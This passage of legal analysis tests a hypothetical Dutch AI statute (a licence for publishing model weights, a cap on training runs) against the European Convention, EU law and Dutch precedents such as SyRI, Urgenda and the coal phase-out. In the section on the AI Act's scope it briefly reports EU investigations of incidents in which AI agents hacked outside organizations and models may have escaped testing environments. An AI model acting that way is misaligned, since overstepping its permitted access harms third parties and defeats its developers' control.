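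Both tests leave national authorities some discretion, which the Strasbourg court calls the margin of appreciation. The margin is wide in tax, economic and environmental policy, where the court accepts most choices that are not plainly unreasonable, and narrow for political speech and the intimate side of private life. Dutch judges apply it by showing restraint towards parliament, but the degree of restraint has varied considerably, as two successful challenges and one failed one illustrate.

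### SyRI, the fraud-detection system

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), was a tool Dutch authorities used to look for fraud in social security, benefits and tax. Municipalities, the tax administration and other bodies could ask the minister to link their files. The system compared the linked data with a secret risk model, and analysts checked the hits by hand. The minister could then issue a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. SyRI had had a legal basis in an Act of Parliament and a decree under it since 2014.

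Several civil-rights organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) found their claims admissible but rejected those of two well-known writers, who could not show that the system had ever processed their data. The organisations did not have to show this because Dutch law allows them to sue on behalf of the people whose interests they promote.

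The court accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, citing undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It saw a pressing social need for the legislation and did not object to linking files or using risk profiles as such. It also said that judges owe the legislature restraint, but that this did not reduce its review to a marginal one.

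The state lost because the law lacked adequate safeguards. The law did not disclose which facts raised someone's risk score or how the model worked and was validated. Nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or that a risk report existed, so they could hardly defend themselves. The authorities that wanted the data decided whether they needed it, and no independent body checked a project beforehand. The authorities had used the system only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for example based on low income or an immigrant background. Because the model was secret, the court could not determine whether the state had dealt with that risk.

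The court held that a state using new technology bears a special responsibility for finding the right balance, a principle it took from a Strasbourg judgment on police DNA databases. It declared that the section of the Act and the chapter of the decree on SyRI had no binding effect. Formally, the declaration applied only to the organisations and the people they represented, but one of the organisations, Privacy First, represents all Dutch citizens. The state did not appeal.

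The Act's drafters had concluded that their bill complied with both Article 8 and the privacy article of the Dutch constitution. The court could reject their conclusion only on Article 8, but this limit did little to disadvantage the claimants, because the treaty test is at least as demanding as the constitutional one.

### The tax on savings

Dutch income tax on savings and investments was 30% of an assumed return, regardless of what people earned from them. From 2017 the tax authorities also assumed a mix of assets, on the theory that wealthier people invest more and save less. For that year the law set the assumed return at 1.63% on savings and 5.39% on investments.

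Under these assumptions, cautious savers could owe more in tax than they earned in interest. In 2017, a single person with €200,000 in a savings account paying 0.2% received €400 in interest and owed roughly €2,000 in tax, because the law treated a large part of the money as invested.

In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled on an earlier version of the tax, which assumed a return of 4%. It found that the tax could breach the right to property if savers could no longer earn that much without taking considerable risk. But it left the repair to the legislature because there were several ways to design a new tax and the choice was political. Only a taxpayer who bore an individual and excessive burden could expect help from a judge.

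On 24 December 2021 the court went further and held that the system in force since 2017 breached the right to property and the ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the Convention. People whose returns fell below the assumed figure paid a disproportionate share of their income, while those with higher returns gained. The legislature had chosen fixed percentages to keep the tax workable, but the court did not consider this a sufficient reason for the difference. Because parliament had not repaired the tax and a replacement was still years away, the court itself ordered that the taxpayer pay tax only on his actual return.

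The ruling concerned one man's tax assessments for two years, but thousands of other taxpayers had objected on the same grounds. In 2022 Parliament passed a repair law that still relied on assumed percentages, but ones that better reflected people's real mix of assets. In June 2024 the Supreme Court found that this law also breached the Convention where a taxpayer's real return was lower than the assumed one.

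The ruling shows that courts can disapply a statute even in tax, where legislatures have a wide margin. It also shows why judges hesitate to do so. Disapplying the provision left a gap in the tax system, and the court had to choose a rule to fill it. Disapplying clause B of the example Act would leave no such gap, since training runs would be legal again. Clause A is more difficult, because a court that objected to the lack of an exception for universities, for example, would have to write one itself or let everyone publish weights without a licence.

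### The coal phase-out

In December 2019 parliament banned the use of coal to generate electricity. Most of the remaining plants could continue for some years, and the most efficient ones until 1 January 2030. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper, which owned three of the plants, sued because the Act contained no general compensation scheme. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands (Ministry of Climate and Energy)*.

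Uniper accepted that the state could prohibit coal to protect the climate, and it did not ask the courts to overturn the ban. It argued that prohibiting coal without compensation breached the right to property. Its plant near Rotterdam had cost about €1.6 billion and officially opened in 2016, which left Uniper less than fifteen years to earn the money back.

The district court in The Hague rejected the claims in November 2022, and the court of appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag) did the same on 24 June 2025. The court of appeal first considered whether the ban amounted to expropriation, because owners who lose their property altogether are normally entitled to compensation. It applied a standard that the Supreme Court had set in 2016 in a case about the ban on fur farming. Under that standard, a measure that ends a business is not expropriation as long as the owner keeps some economic interest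 or a meaningful use for its assets. The court ruled out expropriation because Uniper had a lease of more than 79 years on a well-placed industrial site and had publicly announced plans to produce hydrogen there.

The judges nevertheless assumed, in Uniper's favour, that the plant would have to close and that this would be a very serious interference. The outcome depended on how much the company could have foreseen when it made its final investment decision in April 2009. The court of appeal reviewed years of letters to parliament and policy papers. Ministers had welcomed new coal plants, but always on condition that they fitted within climate policy. A 2005 government report had warned investors that a plant built then would last until around 2050 and would not be allowed to emit any carbon dioxide by then. Uniper had expected to capture and store its emissions, and when that did not happen,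 it had to anticipate a stricter measure.

It made no difference that no law or minister had mentioned a ban before 2009. A professional investor must take account of the kind of measure that official statements point to, even if its exact form is still unknown.

Uniper also argued that the ban would achieve less than it appeared to, because foreign plants would produce some of the missing electricity and other companies could use the emission rights that Dutch plants no longer needed. The court accepted that this might limit the effect to some extent, but the state has wide discretion in choosing environmental measures. Uniper's argument that the state had failed to investigate the consequences properly also failed, because the court now had all the information it needed to judge the balance for itself.

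RWE accepted the outcome, but Uniper went to the Supreme Court. According to Van Doorne's *Climate Change Litigation in Nederland* (2025), a ruling was not expected before the end of 2026. The companies had also started international arbitration under a treaty that protects energy investors. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023) reported to parliament that Germany's highest civil court had confirmed in July 2023 that EU law left no valid basis for such arbitration.

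One owner did receive compensation, for the Hemweg plant in Amsterdam. That plant had to stop burning coal within days of the Act's entry into force, and the European Commission approved €52.5 million in compensation in 2020. Uniper's case differs largely because Uniper had ten years to adjust.

### The cap on training runs as a property case

Suppose a company has built a Dutch data centre to train very large models, and clause B then caps training runs below the size the company had planned. The building, the chips and a long lease are possessions. Profits from models it has not yet trained are much less likely to count as possessions, although the district court in the coal case did not treat the uncertainty of future earnings as a reason to reject the claim, because the companies had a guaranteed long-term right to use their sites.

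The cap regulates how the company may use its property but does not take the property away. Chips that can train a large model can also train smaller ones or run existing models for customers, so the company would find it even harder than Uniper did to show that its property had no meaningful use left. Preventing AI accidents clearly serves the general interest, and the cap is in an Act, so the outcome would depend on the fair-balance test.

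The investor's position depends on when it invested. Calls for limits on large training runs have been public since the open letter of 2023, and the EU has attached legal duties to a compute threshold since 2024. But an open letter is not government policy, and a duty to assess risks does not suggest that a ban will follow. In the coal case, the warnings came from the ministers who would later impose the ban. If Dutch ministers had encouraged companies to build large data centres for AI and never mentioned a possible limit, the investor could argue that it had received encouragement without the condition that defeated Uniper's claim. The state could prevent this argument by announcing early and repeatedly that it might restrict large training runs.

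The transition period would probably matter most. Uniper could use its plant without restriction for ten years after the Act took effect. A cap on computation that applied immediately, perhaps in response to an accident, would give a company no time to recover its costs or find other customers. The state could argue that the danger was too urgent for a long transition, but it would need evidence of the danger. In the coal case it could point to fixed climate obligations that made 2030 the last possible date, but no international obligation sets a date for a cap on computation.

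The company would also argue that the cap would not make the world safer, because developers would move their training runs abroad. Given how the judges in the coal litigation treated a similar argument, this one is unlikely to succeed on its own. It would be stronger if the state also could not show that the cap reduced the danger within the Netherlands, where people could still use models trained elsewhere.

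The hospital group from the start of this section has a better case than the data-centre company. It is not a professional investor in AI, nobody warned it, and it may have paid for capacity that it can use for nothing else. If it cannot cancel the contract or resell the capacity, it could plausibly claim an individual and excessive burden. But the most likely remedy for a property claim is money, so the state could keep the cap if it compensated the few organisations that the cap hits exceptionally hard. Parliament could avoid such lawsuits by including a hardship clause, as it did in the coal Act for operators who were worse affected than their competitors.

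### The licence for model weights and free expression

Article 10 of the Convention gives a developer a stronger argument against clause A. It covers more kinds of material than the Dutch constitution, though it lacks the constitution's flat ban on requiring permission to publish. It protects "information" as well as ideas, which removes some of the difficulty of proving that a file of numbers expresses thoughts or feelings. In 2013 the Strasbourg court considered the convictions of two men behind The Pirate Bay, a website for sharing files, most of them copyrighted. The court rejected their complaint because Sweden had good reason to protect copyright, but accepted that helping others to exchange files fell under Article 10. It has not ruled on model weights, but if running a file-sharing site counts as imparting information, putting one's own research files online probably does too.

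The state would then have to justify the licence requirement. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid prior restraint. In 1991, in a case about British injunctions against newspapers that wanted to publish a former spy's memoirs, it held that the dangers of prior restraint call for the most careful scrutiny. In 2012, in a case about Turkey blocking an entire website service, it added that such measures need a legal framework that tightly controls their scope and ensures effective review by a court.

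Clause A fits these requirements poorly. It does not state when the minister must grant a licence, how long the decision may take or what happens if the minister does not respond. These gaps help an applicant under Dutch administrative law, but they make the Act itself defective under Article 10, because a publisher cannot predict the outcome and a minister could use the licence requirement to suppress research that embarrasses the government.

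The state's best argument that advance control is necessary is that publishing model weights cannot be undone, which is a stronger reason than governments usually have. A court can award damages for a libellous article and order a correction, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If the file gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, punishing the publisher afterwards comes too late.

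But it supports a narrower rule than clause A, because clause A also covers harmless large models. The developer would suggest milder measures, such as a duty to notify the minister and wait thirty days, during which the minister could object on stated grounds. The state would have to explain why such measures were not enough.

The publisher's identity also matters, because states have a wider margin to restrict commercial communication than scientific debate. In 1998 the Strasbourg court ruled for a Swiss researcher, Hans Ulrich Hertel, after Swiss courts had forbidden him to state that food from microwave ovens was dangerous to health. Few shared his view, but it concerned public health, and the court did not think Switzerland could limit debate to generally accepted ideas. A university that publishes model weights so that others can check its findings is closer to Hertel's position than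 a company that releases a model to win customers.

Clause A would probably fail as it stands because it lacks criteria and deadlines. It would have a reasonable chance, at least for models that tests had shown to be dangerous, if it included clear grounds for refusal, a short decision period and a quick appeal to a judge. If a court found a breach, it would disapply clause A in the case before it, and a fine under clause E for publishing without a licence would lose its legal basis.

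Clause C raises a weaker objection. Being forced to publish a safety framework is a form of compelled speech, but the European Court of Human Rights has left open how far Article 10 protects a wish to remain silent. In 2012 it ruled against Christopher Gillberg, a Swedish professor who had defied a court order to hand over research files on children with attention disorders. It did not rule out a right to silence, but it found that he could not use Article 10 to withhold material that belonged to his university.

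The cases differ because a safety framework is the company's own document, but the company is describing its procedures and does not have to endorse an opinion. Courts are also lenient toward rules on commercial communication. Van Doorne notes that in April 2025 a judge refused to suspend The Hague's ban on advertising for flights, petrol cars and other fossil products, and found no conflict with the Convention. Clause C should survive if companies can leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Without that exception, a developer could reasonably argue that the duty makes models less safe.

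Article 8 has little to do with the five clauses as written. It would matter if the state enforced clause B by making cloud companies report who rents large amounts of computing power, or by linking customer files to find hidden training runs. The SyRI judgment indicates that such a system would need disclosed criteria, notice to the people concerned and an independent check beforehand.

### Claims that the state protects people too little

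Human rights can also oblige a state to act. Articles 2 (the right to life) and 8 of the Convention require a government to take reasonable steps against serious dangers it knows or ought to know about. The Dutch government accepted in answer to parliamentary questions that such duties exist for climate change (Tweede Kamer (2024)). Someone who thinks Dutch AI law is too weak could therefore sue the state for stricter rules.

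For a long time, Dutch courts would not order parliament to legislate. In the 1990s the Netherlands failed to implement a European directive on nitrate pollution from farming. The environmental foundation Waterpakt and several other organisations asked the courts to order the state to introduce the necessary legislation. The Supreme Court refused in 2003, even though the state was in breach of EU law. It held that the government and parliament must decide whether and when to make a statute and what it should contain, because these are political decisions, as is the choice to risk proceedings by the European Commission.

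Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, avoided this obstacle by asking for a result and leaving the means to the state. On 20 December 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut Dutch greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The state argued that this amounted to an order to legislate. The court answered that the *Waterpakt* rule only prevents judges from ordering legislation with a particular content, and that the state remained free to choose its measures, whether or not they required new statutes.

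The court derived the duty from Articles 2 and 8. It found a real and immediate risk to the lives and welfare of people in the Netherlands, and explained that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm will only occur decades later. The state had argued that the Netherlands produces a tiny share of the world's emissions. The court replied that each country must do its part, because otherwise every country could use the same excuse.

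The 25% figure came from climate science that governments had accepted. The United Nations climate panel had reported in 2007 that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020 to limit warming to two degrees, and international climate conferences had repeated that range. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% until 2011, and it did not explain why its new, lower target was still responsible. The court could therefore hold the state to the bottom of an accepted range without choosing its own number.

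In April 2024 the Strasbourg court reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It held that Article 8 requires states to adopt binding rules and targets for reducing emissions. It gave states little discretion over how ambitious to be, but much more over how to meet their targets.

The district court in The Hague went further in January 2026, when it ruled on a case Greenpeace had brought against the state over the protection of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, parts of which risk permanent flooding. The court held that the state had breached Article 8 and had discriminated against the islanders by protecting them less well than people in the European Netherlands. It also found that Dutch climate legislation fell short on important points of minimum standards agreed within the United Nations. The Dutch Climate Act requires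 net zero emissions by 2050, but for 2030 it only obliges ministers to "strive" for a 55% reduction. The court gave the state eighteen months to set absolute reduction targets for the whole economy.

The state appealed and asked the court of appeal to suspend the order in the meantime. On 24 November 2026 the court refused, except for aviation and shipping, as Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reported. Greenpeace had deliberately made no claim about those two sectors, so the district court should not have included them. The appeal itself is still pending.

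The Bonaire order is difficult to reconcile with *Waterpakt*. Binding national targets would almost certainly have to go into legislation, so the court has told the state, at least in outline, what a law must contain. The order's defenders can reply that the court prescribed only the kind of target and left the figures and policies to politicians. If the order survives on appeal, there will be very little difference between ordering a result and ordering a statute.

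### What a claimant would have to prove to obtain stronger AI rules

A Dutch foundation that sued the state for allowing anyone to publish the weights of any model would first have to prove a real and immediate risk to people in the Netherlands. In *Urgenda* the parties agreed on the science, but experts disagree about how likely the most serious AI dangers are, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and when they might occur. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers writes for governments, describes that disagreement and does not set a minimum standard that countries have accepted.

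The foundation would do better to choose a specific danger that the state had been warned about, because it would then not have to prove how likely AI is to destroy humanity. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish dump killed 39 people in the slum beside it. An expert report had pointed out the danger two years earlier, but the authorities had taken no effective action. In 2004 the Strasbourg court held Turkey responsible under Article 2. In an equivalent AI case, a government institute would report that a freely available model gives amateurs effective help in making a nerve agent, and the ministry would then take no action for a year.

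The foundation would also need a standard for judging whether the state had done too little. Emissions can be counted in tonnes, and governments had agreed on a percentage reduction, but AI risk has no comparable unit. The EU's AI Act is the closest Europe has to an agreed minimum, but the Netherlands already applies it. The state would argue that it had followed the common European approach, which is usually a good defence at the European Court of Human Rights. The foundation would then have to show why that approach left people exposed to a known danger.

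It is also unclear whether Dutch rules would help. Every country contributes to global warming through its own emissions, however small, but developers in the United States and China train most of the powerful AI models. A Dutch licence requirement for publishing models would not stop a Chinese company from posting its weights online. The reasoning in *Urgenda* that every country must do its part applies only to dangers that start in the Netherlands. The foundation could avoid this problem by asking for measures that protect people wherever a model comes from, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders or stronger security at hospitals and water companies.

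The claim would have to ask for a result rather than a particular law, because an order that parliament adopt a specific clause would conflict with *Waterpakt*. *Waterpakt* would not prevent a court from declaring that the state acts unlawfully by taking no effective measures against a particular danger, or from ordering the state to present a plan within a year. A judge is most likely to grant a modest claim of this kind, because it forces the state to take a position but leaves the choice of measures to the government and parliament.

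People who object to the state's own use of AI have a much easier task. When a ministry uses an algorithm to select people for investigation, the state interferes with their rights, so it has to justify the system under Article 8. The claimants against SyRI did not have to show that the system had harmed anyone.

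## Testing a statute against European Union law

A developer who has lost under the European Convention on Human Rights can still argue that the example Act conflicts with European Union law. This is often the better argument because the EU regulates AI models itself, so the Dutch parliament is no longer free to decide much of what clauses A to E cover.

### Why EU law overrides a Dutch statute

The rule that EU law takes precedence over national law, known as primacy, comes from a dispute over an electricity bill. In 1962 Italy nationalized its electricity industry and transferred it to a state company, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the old companies, refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire and argued that the nationalization breached the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. The Italian government replied that an Italian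 judge had to apply the Italian statute.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, disagreed in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). It held that the member states had permanently limited their sovereignty by joining, and that no later national statute could override the common rules, because those rules would otherwise differ from one country to the next.

In *Simmenthal* (1978), the Court of Justice held that every national court must itself disapply a statute that conflicts with EU law, whether older or newer than the EU rule, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act. An importer of French beef had sought repayment of the fees Italy charged for border health checks, but in Italy only the Constitutional Court could set aside the statute that imposed them.

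Article 94 already let Dutch judges test statutes against treaties, but EU law does not depend on that article. In 2004 the Dutch Supreme Court held, in a case about drivers' rest periods, that EU regulations apply in the Netherlands because of the EU treaties themselves. Repealing Article 94 would therefore not restore the full protection from judicial review that statutes had in 1848. The Dutch government acknowledges in its memorandum that the treaty articles and the primacy of EU law together breached that protection in practice.

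The primacy of EU law also allows arguments that the *Harmonisatiewet* ruling excluded. Legal certainty and proportionality are principles of EU law as well as Dutch law, and they bind a national legislature whenever it acts within the scope of EU law. The hospital group that signed its contract just before the cap on training runs could therefore invoke legal certainty against the Act itself if it could show that EU law governs the cap.

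### The December 2026 ruling on penalty payments

A recent immigration case shows how quickly this can happen. The Dutch immigration service has to decide on an asylum application within six months and often takes far longer. Courts used to set a new deadline and make the service pay the applicant a penalty if it overran, normally €100 a day up to €15,000. *Court rules scrapping fines for overdue asylum decisions illegal* (Darroch, 2026) reported that these penalties cost the service €99 million in the first seven months of 2026. Parliament abolished them for immigration cases from 16 October.

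On 3 December the district court of The Hague, sitting in Amsterdam, ruled in four cases that abolishing the penalty conflicted with EU law. According to the court's announcement, Rechtspraak's *Afschaffing rechterlijke dwangsom in vreemdelingenzaken niet toegestaan* (2026), EU law requires an effective means of forcing the government to decide, and the minister had not replaced the penalty. The court ordered him to decide the four applications soon and attached a penalty to the order, although the statute had removed its power to do so.

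The legislature had ample warning. The Council of State's advisory division pointed out the legal risks in 2021, and its judicial division rejected an earlier abolition in 2022. Tawfik and Struijk set out this history in *Een zegen, de rechter die de wetgever aan de wet houdt*, an opinion article defending the court after two members of parliament had responded to the ruling by arguing that judges should obey the legislature.

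The minister, Bart van den Brink, is appealing to the Council of State. He argues that he was entitled to abolish the penalties because they had no effect on the speed of decisions and so were no longer an effective remedy (Dagblad010's *Asielminister in hoger beroep voor afschaffing dwangsommen IND* (2026)). If the penalties had no effect, that is a good reason to replace them, but it does not obviously justify leaving applicants with nothing in their place.

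The Dutch constitution guarantees a fair trial in all legal disputes, including those about admitting and expelling foreigners, but Article 120 stops judges from testing a statute against that guarantee. The equivalent article of the Convention does not cover immigration cases, so without EU law the four applicants would have had a much weaker claim.

### How much room the AI Act leaves for Dutch rules

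The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can move freely. Once common rules cover a subject completely, a country may not add stricter rules.

The AI Act's text, which the EU amended in July 2026, determines whether the Act is complete in this sense. The Act contains "harmonised rules for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the first recital, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorizes it. The Act authorizes stricter national rules in a few places, for example to protect workers whose employers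 use AI. These exceptions would be unnecessary if member states could set stricter rules in general.

Clause A would probably fail for models that companies release on the European market. The Dutch state could reply that the recital mentions AI systems but not models, and that the Act regulates how developers document models and manage risks without deciding who may publish weights. This reply is not very convincing, because the EU legislature considered open publication when it exempted openly released models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. It also gave the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by having a model withdrawn, and a Dutch minister who could refuse permission for the same models would undermine that arrangement.

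The Dutch licence might bind universities and other non-commercial researchers but not the companies whose models reach the most users. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, and exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that posts weights so that other researchers can check its work may therefore fall outside these rules, which would leave the Netherlands free to regulate it.

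Clause B differs because it caps training runs, which take place before a model reaches the market. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development in that phase, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could still point out that the recital mentions "development" and that the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training is finished. But a duty to notify is not a complete set of rules on training, so the AI Act alone would probably not defeat clause B.

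The boundary between development and market is already a practical problem. The EU is investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents hacked outside organizations, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Commission reads the Act broadly, developers will have more protection from national rules on testing and training, but also more duties to the EU.

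Clause C partly repeats European duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must already assess and reduce those risks, but the AI Act does not require every developer above the Dutch threshold to publish a full safety framework. For models on the European market, a court would probably rule that the Netherlands may not add this publication duty. Clause E could not be used to enforce any clause that a court set aside.

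After the EU has harmonized a subject, a country can ask the Commission for permission to introduce a stricter rule. The country must have new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that country. A general fear of powerful AI meets neither condition.

Italy took the safe course by notifying a draft AI law to the Commission, which criticized parts of it in November 2024. The statute Italy adopted in September 2025 includes a clause under which it creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models.

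The Dutch implementing Act has a similarly modest task. The AI Act applies without it, but each country has to designate the authorities that supervise AI systems and set the penalties for breaches. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government to divide this work among existing regulators, with the two of them coordinating. The Netherlands had no statute in place by the deadline of 2 August 2025. Other member states were late too, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists delays in setting up national supervision as one reason for the changes.

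A Dutch Act implementing the AI Act can organize supervision and set fines within the European limits, but it cannot add a licence or a cap for models that the AI Act covers. Article 120 would bar judges from testing the implementing Act against the Dutch constitution. They could still test all of it against EU fundamental rights, because the Netherlands would be carrying out EU law.

### Notifying the Commission of technical rules

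Even where the AI Act leaves room for national rules, the Dutch government has to report certain bills to the Commission before parliament adopts them. Directive 2015/1535 covers "technical regulations", which include product requirements, bans on making or marketing a product, and rules aimed specifically at online services. The government must then wait three months while the Commission and other member states study the draft. A detailed objection extends the wait to six months for products and four for online services. An urgent procedure covers serious and unforeseeable dangers to public health or safety, but the Commission decides whether the government's reasons justify using it.

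CIA Security, a Belgian company, sold a burglar alarm without the official approval that Belgian law required. It sued two competitors for telling customers so, and they asked the Belgian court to stop it from selling the alarm. Belgium had never notified its approval rules, and the Court of Justice held in 1996 that a company can rely on such an omission and that the national judge must then refuse to apply the rules.

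In *Unilever* (2000) the Court applied this to a country that had notified a rule but had not waited. Unilever delivered olive oil to an Italian buyer, which refused to pay because the labels did not meet a new Italian law. Italy had adopted the law during the waiting period, so the judge could not apply it and the buyer could not rely on it. A state's breach can therefore decide a contract dispute between two companies that had no part in the breach.

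Under Dutch law alone, the courts will not examine whether parliament followed the constitution's procedure for making a statute, as the Van den Bergh case showed in 1961. But under EU law, a missed notification can make the same statute unusable. In 1997, after the Belgian ruling, Dutch ministries found that they had failed to notify hundreds of rules.

Johannes Lemmens, a Dutch drunk driver, then argued that the police could not use his breath test as evidence because the Netherlands had not notified its technical requirements for the testing devices. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1998 because a failure to notify protects people who want to trade in a product that does not meet the rule, but does not protect drivers from the results of a test.

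The example Act would have to meet these requirements if a model counts as a product or if publishing it counts as an online service. The directive covers industrially manufactured products, and services normally provided for payment. A file that a university gives away does not clearly fit either category. But the Court held in 2021, in a case about commercial agents, that supplying software by download for payment can be a sale of goods. If a court took the same approach here, clause A would restrict the marketing of a product and clause B would ban the manufacture of some products.

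The government could avoid the dispute by notifying the bill. This would delay the law by some months, which is tolerable for a planned law but awkward for one that follows an accident. The government would also have to notify any later decision under clause D that made a threshold stricter, because the directive applies equally to statutes and ministerial regulations. If a minister lowered the licence threshold without first notifying the change, developers would have an easy defence.

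### Free movement and the Charter

If neither the AI Act nor the directive defeats a clause, the developer can turn to the EU treaties, which guarantee the free movement of goods, services, capital and businesses between member states. Clause B would stop a German company from renting a Dutch data centre for a large training run, and would make the Netherlands less attractive to foreign developers as a place to set up. Both effects restrict free movement, but a country can justify such restrictions if they serve an important public interest, do not discriminate by nationality, help achieve their aim and go no further than necessary.

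These freedoms usually do not cover purely Dutch situations. A Dutch university that trains a model on its own computers, with no foreign partner or customer, would have difficulty relying on them, but a German company operating in the Netherlands could.

Under the precautionary principle, the state may act before an AI system has caused a disaster and while scientists still disagree about the risk, but it needs a serious assessment of the evidence and may not rely on a purely hypothetical danger. The Netherlands lost a case on this point in 2004. It had refused to allow foods with added vitamins on the market unless the Dutch population needed the extra nutrients. The Court of Justice accepted that a country may require permission for such foods but found that the Dutch authorities had not examined the health risk of each product in enough detail.

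The same reasoning could also be used against clause B, which bans all training runs above a single computation limit, whatever the model is for. The state would have to explain why a large run to predict protein structures is as dangerous as one that produces a general-purpose model. It could argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's abilities before training it, so only a cap on computation works in time. That is a reasonable argument for some limit, but a less persuasive one for a cap without exceptions.

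Clause A's more basic defect is that it lacks criteria and deadlines, which also counted against it under the Convention. The Court accepts licensing schemes only if applicants know the criteria in advance, the procedure is reasonably quick and a judge can review a refusal.

A Dutch licence requirement may not reach foreign developers. Under the EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, the country where an online service is established supervises it, and other countries may act only against a particular service and only for specific reasons. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms established in Ireland. If publishing weights is an online service, a company in Paris could keep posting them for Dutch users without a Dutch licence. The state would then find it hard to show that a licence for Dutch companies alone protects anyone.

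Developers can also invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression, academic freedom, property and the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, but the Court counts a country as doing so when it has to justify a restriction on free movement. In 2020 the Court found that a Hungarian statute setting conditions for foreign universities violated academic freedom. The statute had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. The Charter's protection of academic freedom would be useful to a Dutch university that wanted to publish model weights, since the Convention has no separate article on it.

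The EU legislature faced the same question when it amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In the recitals, it acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained why it considered the interference justified. For example, the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and developers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable safety measures. The recitals make it harder for the Dutch state to argue that banning an AI product raises no free-expression question, though they do not settle whether weights are expression. They also offer a model for a better clause A, which would define the harm to be prevented and let developers publish if they have taken adequate precautions.

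### The national-security exemption

The state can best avoid most of these objections by presenting the example Act as a national-security measure. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act does not affect this power, "regardless of the type of entity" that a state uses to exercise it, and it excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or security purposes.

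The exemption is narrower than it looks. A general-purpose model that anyone can download does not serve exclusively military purposes, so the state would have to rely on its general responsibility for security. In 2020 the Court of Justice considered French and Belgian laws that required telecom companies to retain customer data for the security services. The governments argued that EU law did not apply, but the Court held that a national-security aim does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. EU law does not cover work that the security services do themselves, but it can cover obligations on private companies.

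The Dutch state could distinguish that case, because the Court relied partly on the wording of an EU privacy directive that regulated what telecom companies do with data. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states in broader terms. Still, clause A also imposes obligations on private companies, and the Court would probably not let a country avoid the EU's common rules for AI models just by changing the heading of its statute.

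If EU law applies, the state can still try to justify a restriction on security grounds, but the threat has to be real and serious. In 2023 the Court rejected Hungary's attempt to block the takeover of a gravel quarry by a company with foreign owners, because a risk to local supplies of gravel, sand and clay did not threaten a fundamental interest of society. A model that gives effective help with attacks on the electricity grid comes much closer to posing such a threat. The state would have to limit its rule to such models, show what tests it relied on and give the developer access to a judge. It could not invoke security to protect Dutch companies from competition.

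Export control is another option. In 2023 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for exporting certain advanced chip-making machines, using a provision of EU law that lets a country control goods that are not on the EU's control list for reasons of public security. A similar rule for model weights would have a recognized legal basis, but it would cover only transfers outside the EU and would be difficult to apply to a file that its owner posts online for anyone to download.

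### Who checks the AI Act itself

Dutch developers may object more to the European rules than to anything the Dutch parliament is likely to adopt. A Dutch judge cannot test the AI Act against the Dutch constitution or declare it invalid on any other ground. The second limit comes from Foto-Frost (1987), in which a German court thought the Commission had wrongly decided that an importer owed customs duty. The Court of Justice held that national judges may reject a challenge to an EU measure but may not uphold one, because the same rule could then be valid in one member state and invalid in another. Judges who seriously doubt a measure's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

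The direct route is an action for annulment. Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can always bring one. Individuals and companies can challenge legislation only if it concerns them directly and individually. The Court has interpreted "individually" very strictly since 1963, when it held that Plaumann, a Hamburg importer of clementines, was not individually concerned because anyone could import clementines. Nearly all AI developers have the same problem with the AI Act, since its duties apply to anyone who trains a large enough model.

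The time limit is also short, at two months plus some days for publication and distance. It ended in October 2024 for the original AI Act and in October 2026 for this year's amendments. A challenger now has to contest a specific decision that applies the rules. If a Dutch regulator fines a company for its AI system, the company can argue in a Dutch court that the underlying EU rule is invalid, and the court can refer the question. This route hardly works for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces the rules for them itself, which leaves no Dutch decision to contest. The developer has to wait for a Commission decision, challenge it in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and argue there that the underlying rule is invalid.

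The EU courts sometimes strike down legislation. In 2014, after referrals from Ireland and Austria, the Court of Justice invalidated an entire directive that required telecom companies to retain data on nearly everyone in Europe. It reviewed the directive strictly because the data retention seriously interfered with privacy. The Court is far more restrained in technical and scientific matters.

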